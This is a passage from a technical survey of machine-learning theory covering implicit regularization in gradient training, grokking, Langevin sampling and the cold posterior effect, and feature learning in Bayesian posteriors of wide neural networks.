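Researchers had conjectured that gradient flow on a matrix factorization with small initial weights minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a counterexample with a 2 × 2 matrix W. The network is trained on three entries, W₁₂ = 1, W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and has to fill in W₁₁. Minimizing either the nuclear norm or the sum of squared entries gives W₁₁ = 0.

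The network computes W as a product of two or more matrices. Razin and Cohen assume that consecutive matrices start out balanced in size, and show that the determinant W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁ keeps its sign throughout training. Any exact solution has a determinant of −1, so if the determinant starts out positive, the network can approach a solution but never reach one. As it approaches one, W₁₂W₂₁ approaches 1, and W₁₁W₂₂ must stay greater than W₁₂W₂₁. When W₂₂ is 0.01 and W₁₂ and W₂₁ are close to 1, W₁₁ must be at least about 100. As the loss goes to zero, W₁₁ grows without limit, and so does every norm of W.

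For common random initializations, the determinant starts positive with probability ½, however small the weights are. If the target for W₂₂ is 0.01 instead of exactly zero, W₁₁ stays finite but still ends at 100 or more.

Every exact solution has rank 2, but the matrix approaches rank 1 as W₁₁ grows. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that gradient flow favours low rank rather than small norms. For a network with two matrices, the smallest weights that fit the data give W₁₁ = 0, so a Gaussian prior on the weights would give a very different solution from training without weight decay.

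### A single ReLU neuron

A norm is only one kind of penalty, but Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, rule out every nontrivial function of the weights for an even simpler network, f(x) = σ(w·x), where σ is the ReLU. They start gradient flow at w = 0 and use three training examples:

- input (3, −1, 0) with target 16
- input (4, 2, 0) with target 18
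- input (0, γ, γ) with target 0, where γ is a number we can vary.

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three for any s ≤ 0, whatever γ is. At the start of training, the third input may produce a positive output, and gradient flow then lowers the third weight to reduce it. Once the neuron is inactive on this input, its gradient is zero and the third weight stops changing. The final value of s therefore depends on γ:

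| γ | Final s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | Between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | Between −0.22 and −0.20 |

If gradient flow always minimized a penalty R(w), all four points would have to minimize R on this line. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to all weights by rotating and rescaling the examples, and prove that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

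With a ReLU activation, if gradient flow from zero reaches a solution, that solution's weight norm is provably at most twice the smallest norm that fits the data. If the activation function is strictly increasing instead, gradient flow finds exactly the solution closest to its starting point.

They obtain a similar impossibility result for a network with one hidden ReLU unit, partly using an assumption supported by experiments. For this network, a fixed penalty can express only the tendency of the two layers to have equal norms.

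Vardi and Shamir leave open whether a simple penalty that depends on the data could work. The dependence needs some restriction, because otherwise we could assign a penalty of 0 to whatever weights training finds and 1 to all others. Such a penalty would always be correct but explain nothing, and it would not be a prior.

### Ruling out penalties does not rule out posteriors

These results concern solutions that minimize a fixed penalty. Bayesian methods can also produce a posterior average or sample, which need not minimize such a penalty.

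The single ReLU neuron shows the difference. Its three weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, and the labels have no noise. The first two examples fix the first two weights at 5 and −1. If γ = 0, the third example has no effect, so the posterior mean of the third weight is 0. If γ is positive, the third weight can't be greater than 1, and its posterior mean is about −0.29. The prior is the same in both cases, but a penalty with a single minimum along this line could not select both posterior means. So a method's failure to minimize a fixed penalty is not evidence that it isn't Bayesian.

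Gradient flow on this neuron still doesn't follow a posterior of this kind. Exactly the same weights fit the examples for γ = 1, 2 and 5, so with noiseless labels Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for all three, whatever the prior, but gradient flow gives three different answers. This argument doesn't apply if the likelihood allows for noisy labels, and a training procedure that adds noise to its steps might behave differently.

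### Grokking

In some experiments, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Researchers call this grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain it as a change of regime. The network first fits the data lazily, using its initial features, and later learns features that generalize. They expect a delay under three conditions:

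- The network starts in the lazy regime.
- Its initial tangent kernel is poorly suited to the labels.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

The diagonal network shows how weight decay can cause this change by gradually reducing the effective initialization scale. With decay coefficient λ, the product uᵢvᵢ shrinks as α² exp(−2λt) instead of staying at α². The slopes at time t therefore minimize Q_α, with α replaced by α exp(−λt), among all slopes with the same training outputs.

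Suppose α = 1, λ = 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01. The network fits the training example in about 20 steps, with slopes close to (0.2, 0.4). It then moves down the table of solutions, reaching (0.067, 0.467) after about 230,000 steps and (0.007, 0.496) after about 460,000. If only the second input actually matters, the test error keeps falling long after the training error has become negligible. This improvement is gradual, unlike the sudden improvement in many grokking experiments.

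*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the same two phases more generally, with training first converging quickly to the lazy solution and then drifting slowly towards the rich one. It describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the transition, which tends to happen later and less sharply without it.

If a large initial scale causes the delay, reducing the scale should remove it. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in several settings, and lists smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger targets as ways to remove the delay. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that larger output scales delayed generalization in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*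 (2025) notes that the weight norm often correlates with grokking but that its causal role remains unclear.

Grokking means that what plays the role of the prior can depend on when training stops. In the diagonal network, stopping early gives the solution for the original α, while long training with weight decay almost completely removes the effect of α.

### Imbalance between layers

The regime depends on the relative sizes of the layers as well as their overall scale. In the earlier two-weight network f(x) = abx, the starting points (0.1, 0.1) and (10, 0.001) both give the same function, with slope 0.01. At x = 1 the tangent kernel is a² + b², and gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. When we train the slope to 1, the kernel of the balanced network grows from 0.02 to 2. The kernel of the unbalanced network changes by only about 0.02%, because training mostly changes b, so that network is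 lazy.

*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) gives an exact version of this for diagonal networks with two layers. The regime depends on α/(1 − s²). α is now the product of a unit's two initial weights, and s measures their imbalance, from 0 for equal weights to ±1 when one dominates. The ratio is 0.01 for the balanced network and about 25 for the unbalanced one. Small initial weights therefore lead to rich training only if they are not too unbalanced.

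The direction of the imbalance also matters in other models. In the model of *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), feature learning generally occurs when the second layer starts with larger weights than the first and the feature-learning strength (the inverse of the output scale) is high.

More feature learning does not always improve generalization. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) points out that intermediate strengths of feature learning tend to work best in practice. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for some tasks, networks generalize best between the lazy and rich extremes. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) identifies settings where a single feature-learning step gives lower error than the best regression without it, and others where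 it does not.

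## Adding noise so that training samples the posterior

Plain gradient descent ends at a single solution, which can depend on the starting weights and on when training stops. If we keep weight decay and add the right amount of random noise to every step, the weights keep moving. In the long run, they spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability under a Gaussian prior, so weight decay corresponds exactly to that prior. But some researchers who sampled such posteriors in real networks got worse predictions than SGD gives, and the reason is still in dispute.

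### How decay and noise produce a posterior

Physicists call gradient descent with added noise Langevin dynamics. Each step is

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) + √(2ηT) ξ,

where ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussians and T is the temperature.

Let E(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² be the penalized loss, and let ρ be the density of the weights across many runs. As in the earlier calculation for weight directions, the pull of the gradient and the spread from the noise cancel, for small steps, when

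ρ∇E + T∇ρ = 0.

The solution is

ρ ∝ exp(−E/T) = exp(−L(w)/T) × exp(−λ‖w‖²/(2T)).

If T = 1/n, the left factor is the likelihood. The right factor is a Gaussian prior with variance T/λ = 1/(nλ), the same variance we got earlier from the penalty. Decay pulls the weights towards zero, noise spreads them out, and the prior variance is the variance at which the two balance. Raising λ only narrows the prior, but raising T widens it and weakens the effect of the data.

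Without data, the variance of a weight that starts at s₀² is approximately

s² + (s₀² − s²) exp(−2ηλt)

after t steps, where s² = T/λ. In the earlier example with n = 50,000 and λ = 0.0005, s² is 0.04, while He initialization gave a variance of 0.0035. For η = 0.1, the difference shrinks by a factor of e every 10,000 steps, so after 50,000 steps the variance is within 1% of 0.04. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same point for very wide networks, where the parameters of training determine the prior variance and the initialization does not. Even if every run starts from the same weights w₀, Langevin dynamics eventually samples the same posterior.

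Turning off the noise can change the average prediction as well as the spread. In the linear network with 100 units and one observation, the slope averages about 0.91 over a long run with noise, but training without noise moves toward the posterior mode, where the slope is 0.

### Why SGD is a different process

SGD's noise comes from choosing batches at random. If this noise has variance σ² in every component of the gradient, it corresponds to a temperature of ησ²/2, as it did for weight directions. SGD would sample the posterior only if this temperature equaled 1/n, but the temperature changes with the learning rate and the batch size, and it falls almost to zero once the network fits every example.

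The noise also depends on direction. Near a minimum with curvature h, SGD settles at a variance of about ησ²/(2h), while the posterior variance under a wide prior is 1/(nh). Under the common approximation that σ² is proportional to h, SGD spreads equally in all directions, but the posterior has four times the variance in a direction with a quarter of the curvature.

Smaller steps help if we add Langevin noise to SGD. The variance of the added noise is proportional to η, while the variance of the batch noise is proportional to η², so the added noise dominates when η is small enough. But small steps make sampling slow, and barriers between low-loss regions can make it infeasible. The time needed to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows roughly like exp(ΔL/T). With n = 50,000, a barrier of 0.01 in the mean loss gives a factor of exp(500). A sampler can therefore move between distant solutions only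 if some route between them avoids such barriers.

### The slow drift of very wide networks

In *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023) use Langevin dynamics to connect the two kernels of very wide networks. They assume squared error, weak noise and infinitely wide hidden layers. The weights start with variance σ₀², while weight decay and noise correspond to a prior variance of σ².

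At first, the gradient of the loss is much stronger than the decay and the noise, so training is almost deterministic and follows the formulas based on Θ. Each network's predictions therefore depend on its initial function. Once the network fits the data, the remaining gradient is about as weak as the decay and the noise. The weights then move randomly among the settings that fit the data, and over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps the distribution of functions approaches the posterior based on K, with prior variance σ².

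In the earlier ReLU example, there was one training input, with label y, and a new input 60 degrees from it. The mean prediction at the new input would be 0.47y after the fast phase and 0.61y at the end of the drift, although the output on the training example stays close to y during the drift.

Avidan and colleagues derive both values from one time-dependent kernel. For two times separated by u, the kernel is the average inner product of the output's gradients at those times, multiplied by exp(−Tu/σ²). At the start of training it equals Θ. Its integral over all past times, multiplied by T/σ², gives K. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, if σ₀ = σ and we measure time in units of σ²/T, the kernel is 2K exp(−2u). At u = 0 this equals 2K, which is Θ for this network, and the area under the curve is K.

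In a simulation with two classes of CIFAR-10 images, the test loss fell quickly and then fluctuated for a long time. The training loss stayed low while the standard deviation of the weights slowly grew from σ₀ to σ.

For ReLU networks, the weight variance only rescales the kernel. The variance matters more for sigmoid-like units, which are nearly linear when their weights are small and resemble step functions when their weights are large. A network of such units can generalize like a linear model after the fast phase and quite differently later. The test error can also rise and fall during the drift, so running the sampler longer does not always reduce it.

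The random walk needs a continuing signal from the data to maintain test performance. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports a simulation in which the last layer was frozen after the network had fitted its data, while the hidden weights drifted at random. Test performance deteriorated, whereas under full Langevin dynamics it stayed stable because the last layer kept adjusting to changes in the hidden layers.

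Ordinary training usually stops before the drift finishes, and the features of these networks barely change. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) shows that, in the lazy regime, the kernel depends on the order in which width, training time and temperature go to their limits.

### Real networks and the cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and of a text network on IMDb film reviews. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Their sampler added momentum to Langevin dynamics and estimated gradients from batches. It also reduced the step size during each of its repeated cycles, so that batch noise and the error from finite steps were small by the end. For CIFAR-10 they saved 27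 networks from a run of 1,500 epochs and averaged the networks' predictions.

Wenzel and colleagues also varied the temperature τ = nT, measured relative to its Bayesian value, so the true posterior has τ = 1. At that temperature, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and log-loss improved considerably for τ below 0.1, and even at τ = 0.0001 the average was better than both the average at τ = 1 and SGD. On the film reviews, the best values of τ were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They call this improvement below τ = 1 the cold posterior effect.

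Lowering τ at a fixed λ reduces the noise without changing the penalized loss. This is equivalent to observing every example 1/τ times and multiplying the prior variance by τ. At τ = 0 only the MAP estimate remains, so a cold posterior lies between the Bayesian posterior and the point estimate we seek with weight decay.

Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average when both the prior and the likelihood are correct. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this in small networks. When they used artificial data generated by networks drawn from the prior, τ = 1 was best. An improvement at lower temperatures on real data therefore suggests that something is wrong with the model or the sampler.

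They also tested whether SGD benefits from its initialization in a way that sampling destroys. They trained the residual network with SGD, then switched to the sampler for 500 epochs and back to SGD. SGD recovered its original accuracy, so it does not need a fresh draw from the initialization distribution to reach a good solution. Peleg and Hein similarly saw SGD improve networks that guess-and-check had found. But the sampler may have stayed close to the region that SGD first reached, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about other starting points.

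### A much more accurate sampler

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the comparison using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as a particle sliding over the surface of the penalized loss. In each round, the particle gets a random push and moves in many small steps, using exact gradients over the whole training set. HMC then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error from the finite step size.

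On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and the three runs together took more computation than 60 million epochs of SGD. Izmailov and colleagues used no data augmentation and kept τ at 1. The table compares HMC with other methods on ordinary test images and on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. It also gives the share of ordinary test images on which each method's top class matched HMC's. For HMC itself, this share is the agreement between one run and the other two.

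| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Langevin dynamics with batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

HMC was also more accurate than SGD on CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. These results suggest that the true posterior can predict well, but they don't show that HMC is better than SGD as engineers use it. With augmentation, the SGD network of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it had a slightly different architecture and more training images. HMC also did badly on corrupted images, where a lower temperature improved its accuracy.

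The averaged predictions of 50 SGD networks agreed with those of HMC about as often as Langevin sampling's did. Independent training runs can therefore approximate a posterior's predictions without sampling from it, much as they can in the very wide networks discussed earlier.

Even HMC still depended somewhat on its starting point. By a standard diagnostic, the runs differed little in about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but differed greatly in some individual weights, so they were sampling different parts of weight space. The predictions matter more here, and their diversity within a single run suggests that the posterior contains connected regions with many different functions.

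### Is the prior to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew residual networks from this prior, each network put most CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an unreasonable prior belief about photographs. Among fully connected networks, deeper and wider ones needed lower temperatures. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and with a variance of 0.001 the predictions were poor at every temperature.

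The variance test is weaker than it looks because the residual network used batch normalization. This made most of its weights scale-invariant, and for such weights the exact posterior over directions does not depend on the prior variance. The test therefore mainly changed the prior on the remaining parameters, such as those of the output layer, and did not test a prior that favours some directions over others.

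Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well, and every variance they tried outperformed SGD. Normalization explains part of this robustness for their image network too, but their film-review network was also robust and has no normalization layers. On film reviews, a heavier-tailed logistic prior gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for a Gaussian. They conclude that the architecture influences the prior over functions more than the weight prior does.

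### Augmentation, curation and sampler error

Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for the image results. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped each image, which gives up to 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of it, but their likelihood counted each image only once. If every version were an independent observation, the likelihood should count each image up to 162 times. Because the versions are very similar, the right count is between 1 and 162, and a posterior that counts each image only once is too warm.

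When Izmailov and colleagues turned off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Removing batch normalization made little difference. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and concluded that the effect remained, though they called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues judged from those results that τ = 1 was close to optimal.

Aitchison has proposed that the effect comes from the way people assemble data sets. Suppose two annotators label an image independently, each choosing "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3, and the image enters the data set only if they agree. It enters as "cat" with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and as "dog" with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and is discarded with probability 0.42. Squaring the likelihood is therefore correct for this data set, although it looks like cooling the likelihood to τ =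 ½. Curation alone can't explain Izmailov and colleagues' result, because turning off augmentation removed the effect without changing the CIFAR-10 labels.

An inaccurate sampler could also make the true posterior look worse than it is. Wenzel and colleagues checked several quantities whose values under Langevin dynamics are known, and their measurements matched the known values. In small networks, their sampler closely matched HMC. The cold posterior effect also appeared at every batch size from 32 to 256, so batch noise alone does not explain it. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Langevin sampling reached 89.3% accuracy, which is further evidence that a sampler using little compute can do well at τ = 1.

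The results on film reviews are harder to explain. Neither team used augmentation there, yet Wenzel and colleagues found the best predictions below τ = 1, and Izmailov and colleagues found them at τ = 1. The two teams used different samplers and different prior variances (1 and 1/40, respectively), and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled on a single cause of the effect. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats it as a reason to question both the priors and the sampling methods. It cites work arguing that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model.

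Another explanation, cited in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), is that the posterior at τ = 1 underfits. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, each direction that the data constrain adds about τ/(2n) to the average training loss of a sampled network. With n = 50,000 examples and 100,000 such directions, the extra loss at τ = 1 is 1, enough to reduce a probability of nearly 1 for the correct answer to about 0.37. At τ = 0.1, the extra loss is 0.1. This may be why larger networks needed lower temperatures in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, although averaging over many samples can offset some of the loss.

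The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian Q-learning, where an agent uses a posterior over networks to estimate the value of its actions. Lower temperatures clearly went with higher scores in a set of simplified Atari games. The paper also cites a proof that, under several conditions, tempering makes no difference to predictions when the sample is large. The proof doesn't cover an agent's early decisions, because the agent starts with very little data.

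## Feature learning in Bayesian posteriors of wide networks

Under a standard Gaussian prior, an infinitely wide network has the fixed kernel K, so its posterior can't learn features. The features stay fixed only because of how the prior variance usually scales with width. If the width is finite, or if the output weights have a smaller prior variance, Bayesian updating from a fixed prior can change the features a great deal.

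### How labels reweight the hidden weights

Consider a network with N hidden units and P training examples,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

with independent Gaussian priors on all the weights. The output weights aᵢ have variance s². If we hold the hidden weights W fixed, the outputs on the training inputs are sums of Gaussian variables. They are therefore jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

C = s² Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

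where the vector φᵢ lists the activations of unit i on the P inputs. If the labels y have Gaussian noise of variance v, averaging over the output weights gives the evidence for W:

log p(y | W) = −½ yᵀ(C + vI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(C + vI) + constant.

The posterior over the hidden weights is proportional to p(W) p(y | W), so it favours hidden weights whose activations make the observed labels probable.

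Suppose there are two training inputs, both with label 1 and no noise. One setting of the hidden weights gives outputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and another gives the same variance and no correlation. The evidence is 2.6 times higher for the correlated setting. If the labels were 1 and −1, it would be 33 times higher for the uncorrelated setting. Conditioning on the labels therefore raises the probability of features that are similar for inputs with the same label.

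Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) extend this to deep networks in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*. They show that the prior over functions is exactly a mixture of Gaussian processes, each with its own kernel. Conditioning on the labels gives more weight to the processes with high evidence. On this view, feature learning is Bayesian updating over kernels.

### Why width freezes the features

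In a wide network, the prior puts almost all its probability on kernels close to K, so the labels can change the kernel only slightly. For example, consider a network of N linear units, f(x) = Σ aᵢbᵢx, with hidden weights of variance 1 and output weights of variance 1/N. The only training input is x = 1, with label 2 and no noise. The evidence depends on the hidden weights only through their mean square, q, which has mean 1 and variance 2/N under the prior.

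The label is two standard deviations from zero when q = 1, so the evidence favours a larger q. The posterior mean of q is about 1 + 3/N, which is 1.03 for 100 units and 1.0003 for 10,000. To first order, the shift is the prior variance of q (2/N) times the slope of the log evidence at q = 1 (3/2).

The same comparison applies to nonlinear networks. Changing the kernel by a fixed amount requires a shift in the distribution of all N units, which lowers the log prior by an amount proportional to N. The log evidence is of order P, so if N grows while P stays fixed, the prior dominates and the kernel approaches K.

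Fischer and colleagues find that the features adapt most when the prior distribution of kernels is wide, just as the variance of q limits how far q shifts in the example. The distribution is especially wide near critical settings, which lie at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour in a deep network. One such setting is the onset of chaos. With smaller weights, different inputs produce increasingly similar signals in deeper layers, while with larger weights even similar inputs produce increasingly different ones.

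### When the data grow with the width

If P grows in proportion to N, the evidence and the prior are of the same order, and the kernel is no longer fixed at infinite width. In a linear network with one hidden layer, however, only the kernel's scale can change. If we hold the output weights fixed instead of the hidden weights, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance rK, where r is the sum of the squared output weights. The labels therefore carry information about r, but not about the kernel's shape.

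Let α = P/N and S = yᵀK⁻¹y/P, which is about 1 for labels that are typical under the prior. For large N and noiseless labels, the posterior concentrates where

r² − (1 − α)r − αS = 0.

When S = 4, the labels are twice as large as is typical under the prior, and r is close to 1 for tiny α, 1.23 for α = 0.1 and 2 for α = 1.

According to Fischer and colleagues, *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) found that kernels in deep linear networks likewise change only in scale. This is a very limited form of feature learning, because the network in effect adjusts how strongly it regularizes but doesn't learn which inputs are similar. With noiseless labels, multiplying the kernel by r leaves the posterior mean, K_xX K_XX⁻¹ y, unchanged because r cancels, and only the variance is multiplied by r. With noisy labels, multiplying the kernel by r has the same effect on the mean as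 dividing the noise variance by r.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) likewise summarizes later work by Pacelli and others as showing that a fully connected network is equivalent to a kernel method with the best regularization when the width is proportional to the number of examples. The summary also reports that convolutional networks learn more informative features. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) derives a formula for the test error of a network with one hidden layer in this limit, and connects such networks to Student's t-processes, which are Gaussian processes whose overall scale is random.

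In nonlinear networks, the kernel can change by more than a single scale factor. The equations of Fischer and colleagues let every entry of the kernel change, and the labels shift the last layer's kernel towards yyᵀ, whose entries are positive for pairs of inputs with same-sign labels and negative for other pairs.

### A prior that lets features change at infinite width

Features can also change at infinite width with a fixed number of examples if the output weights have a prior variance of order 1/N² instead of 1/N. This choice, called mean-field scaling, is equivalent to dividing the output by N and giving each aᵢ a variance of 1.

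In the linear example, the prior variance of the output is now q/N. For N = 100 and q = 1, a label of 2 is 20 standard deviations from zero. The log evidence is about −2N/q, so it is now of the same order as the prior's resistance. The two balance where

q² − q − 4 = 0,

which gives q = 2.56 however wide the network is. A random network is very unlikely to produce an output of 2, but when one does, it is usually because its hidden weights are larger as well as its output weights.

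*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* gives the same equation for linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, with the feature-learning strength in place of the label. In a deeper network with three hidden layers, a feature-learning strength of 2 and no noise, the size of the kernel along the direction of the labels rises from 1 under the prior to 1.75, 3.06 and 5.35 in successive layers.

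Noisy labels complicate the claim that a prior produces this learning. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, note that the mean-field prior over functions concentrates on a single function as the width grows, which in our example is zero everywhere. If the label has a fixed noise variance of 1, the posterior mean of the output is only about 0.02 for N = 100, and it goes to zero as N grows. To keep learning, we must shrink the assumed noise variance in proportion to 1/N, which gives a cold posterior whose temperature depends on the network's width.

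The prior may also have to depend on the number of examples, P. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, reduce the prior variance as P increases because they find that the output weights would otherwise grow with P and undo the mean-field scaling. Weight decay with a fixed coefficient also reduces the prior variance as P increases.

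Approximate posteriors can change with width differently from the exact one. Zhang and Randrianarisoa study linear networks with the standard variance of order 1/N, and approximate the posterior by independent Gaussians. In the earlier linear network with one observation, the approximate mean of every unit reverts to zero once there are more than 100 units, just as the MAP slope did, although the observation still changes the exact posterior. Lowering the temperature as width grows can recover either the right mean or the right variance, but no schedule of the form they study recovers both.

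### The same kernel with different codes

A kernel measures how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, but not which units are active. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled the posterior under mean-field scaling and looked at individual units. In one test, the inputs were mutually orthogonal and randomly assigned to three classes, half to one class and a quarter to each of the others. The networks usually had one hidden layer of 500 units, with 500 training examples.

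The activation function determined how the units represented the classes:

| Activation | What the units did |
|---|---|
| Linear | All units responded to all classes, with different strengths |
| Sigmoid | Large groups of units responded to the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | Three very active units responded to one class each, while the rest carried little information about the task |

The sparse ReLU code is possible because one unit with unusually large weights can produce the whole output. If the output is divided by N, the unit's input and output weights must both be of order √N. This lowers the log prior by an amount proportional to N, as does a small change in every unit. In our linear example, producing the label with one unit lowers the log prior by about 2N, but spreading it across all the units lowers the log prior by only 1.09N, so all the units contribute. Which option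 lowers the log prior less can depend on the activation function.

The codes also depended on the labels. In the sigmoid network, the target was 1 for the correct class and a smaller number for the others. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky raised that number from 0.1 to 0.5, some combinations of classes disappeared from the code and a group of units that responded to all three classes appeared. The code therefore depends on the architecture and the data as well as the Gaussian prior.

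Strong features don't necessarily give better predictions. With two classes labelled 1 and −1 and many orthogonal inputs, the last kernel of a linear network changes from the identity matrix I to about I + yyᵀ, where y is the vector of labels. Inputs from the same class now have similar activations, which were orthogonal under the prior, but the mean prediction is the same as with fixed features. On the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, with 100 training images, the linear network had a lower test error than the fixed-kernel Gaussian process only because its predictions varied less between posterior samples. The sigmoid network also had a slightly better mean prediction.

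On three classes of CIFAR-10, again with 100 training images, the sigmoid network's code was clear on the training images but disappeared on test images, where the error was high. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units reached 45% accuracy with all ten classes and all 50,000 training images. A fully connected Bayesian network can therefore learn features that do not generalize.

### How unlikely a function is

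Mean-field scaling gives a natural measure of complexity, namely how fast the prior probability of a function falls as the network gets wider. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, use the theory of large deviations, which studies the probabilities of very rare events. If h is the vector of outputs on a fixed set of inputs, its prior probability is roughly exp(−N I(h)), where

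I(h) = min over kernels κ of [½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + J(κ)].

The first term is the penalty on h under a Gaussian process with kernel κ, and J(κ) measures how unlikely that kernel is. A fixed-kernel prior has only the first term, with κ = K. In the linear example with fixed features, the penalty for an output of 2 would be 2 per unit. Raising q to 2.56 reduces the first term to 0.78 and adds a penalty of 0.31 for the unusual hidden weights, for a total of 1.09.

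Conditioning on data adds the training loss to I(h). Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the most probable kernel then differs from K unless all the labels are zero. The ranking of functions comes entirely from the prior, but the most probable kernel for a given function depends on that function, so a prior chosen in advance can still produce features that depend on the data.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask which functions this ranking makes easy to learn. They consider functions of d inputs that are each −1 or 1, and define a function's cost as

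−(1/N) log(prior probability of an error of at most ε).

A proof for networks of fixed depth with bounded activations shows that an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn a family of functions from a number of examples polynomial in d if and only if networks of polynomial size can compute those functions accurately. The cost is then also polynomial in d.

Part of the proof shows that a function a small network can compute can't be too unlikely in a wide one. We can replace each unit of the small network with many slightly noisy copies. The resulting reduction in probability per unit depends on the size of the small network, but not on the number of copies. For the opposite direction, Vaintrob and Hänni keep a limited number of units from a wide learned network and replace the part of their activity that doesn't matter with fresh random noise.

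The difference from fixed kernels can be large, for example in learning parity functions. A parity function returns 1 if a chosen subset of its inputs contains an even number of −1s, and −1 otherwise. Small networks can compute parities, but fixed-kernel methods can need more than polynomially many examples to learn them. The theorem does not bound computing time, however, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find the posterior.

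Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, turn prior probabilities into rough estimates of how much data a network needs. They show that training on P examples can raise the log probability of closely matching the target by at most Pk/(2v), where v is the noise variance and k is the mean squared error of random networks on the training set. If a random network closely matches the target with probability exp(−1,000), and k = v, learning the target takes at least about 2,000 examples.

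Since the prior probability is hard to compute, Rubin and colleagues compare simple ways in which a network could match the target. In each layer, the units can behave as they do under the prior, amplify one useful feature while staying Gaussian, or specialize individually. The combination with the highest estimated prior probability predicts both how much data the network needs and what kind of features will appear. They tested these predictions on fully connected networks, convolutional networks, and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions. The method is heuristic, and the bound is weak when v is very small.

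### Features can appear suddenly

The posterior of a finite-width network can stay almost unchanged as examples are added, then change abruptly once there are enough. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* studies this with ReLU networks of 512 hidden units that learn the parity of a few input coordinates. The weights do not align with the relevant coordinates until the number of examples passes a critical value. Some units then align with them, and the test error falls quickly, whereas a fixed-kernel model improves only gradually.

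An approximation in which every unit responds only to the average of the others predicts roughly when the change begins, but greatly underestimates the improvement that follows. In the real networks, a few units become strongly aligned with the target, which leaves less error for the other units to learn from. The approximation matches the results much better if each input coordinate has its own prior variance, learned from the data. The exact posterior doesn't need this addition, since the sampled networks had a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every coordinate.

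Barbier and colleagues find similar transitions when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. They train a network with one hidden layer on data from a "teacher" network of the same architecture, and use the correct prior. With few examples, the posterior captures only combinations of the teacher's weights, but as the number of examples grows, the trained network's hidden units align with individual teacher units, starting with the teacher units that have the largest output weights.

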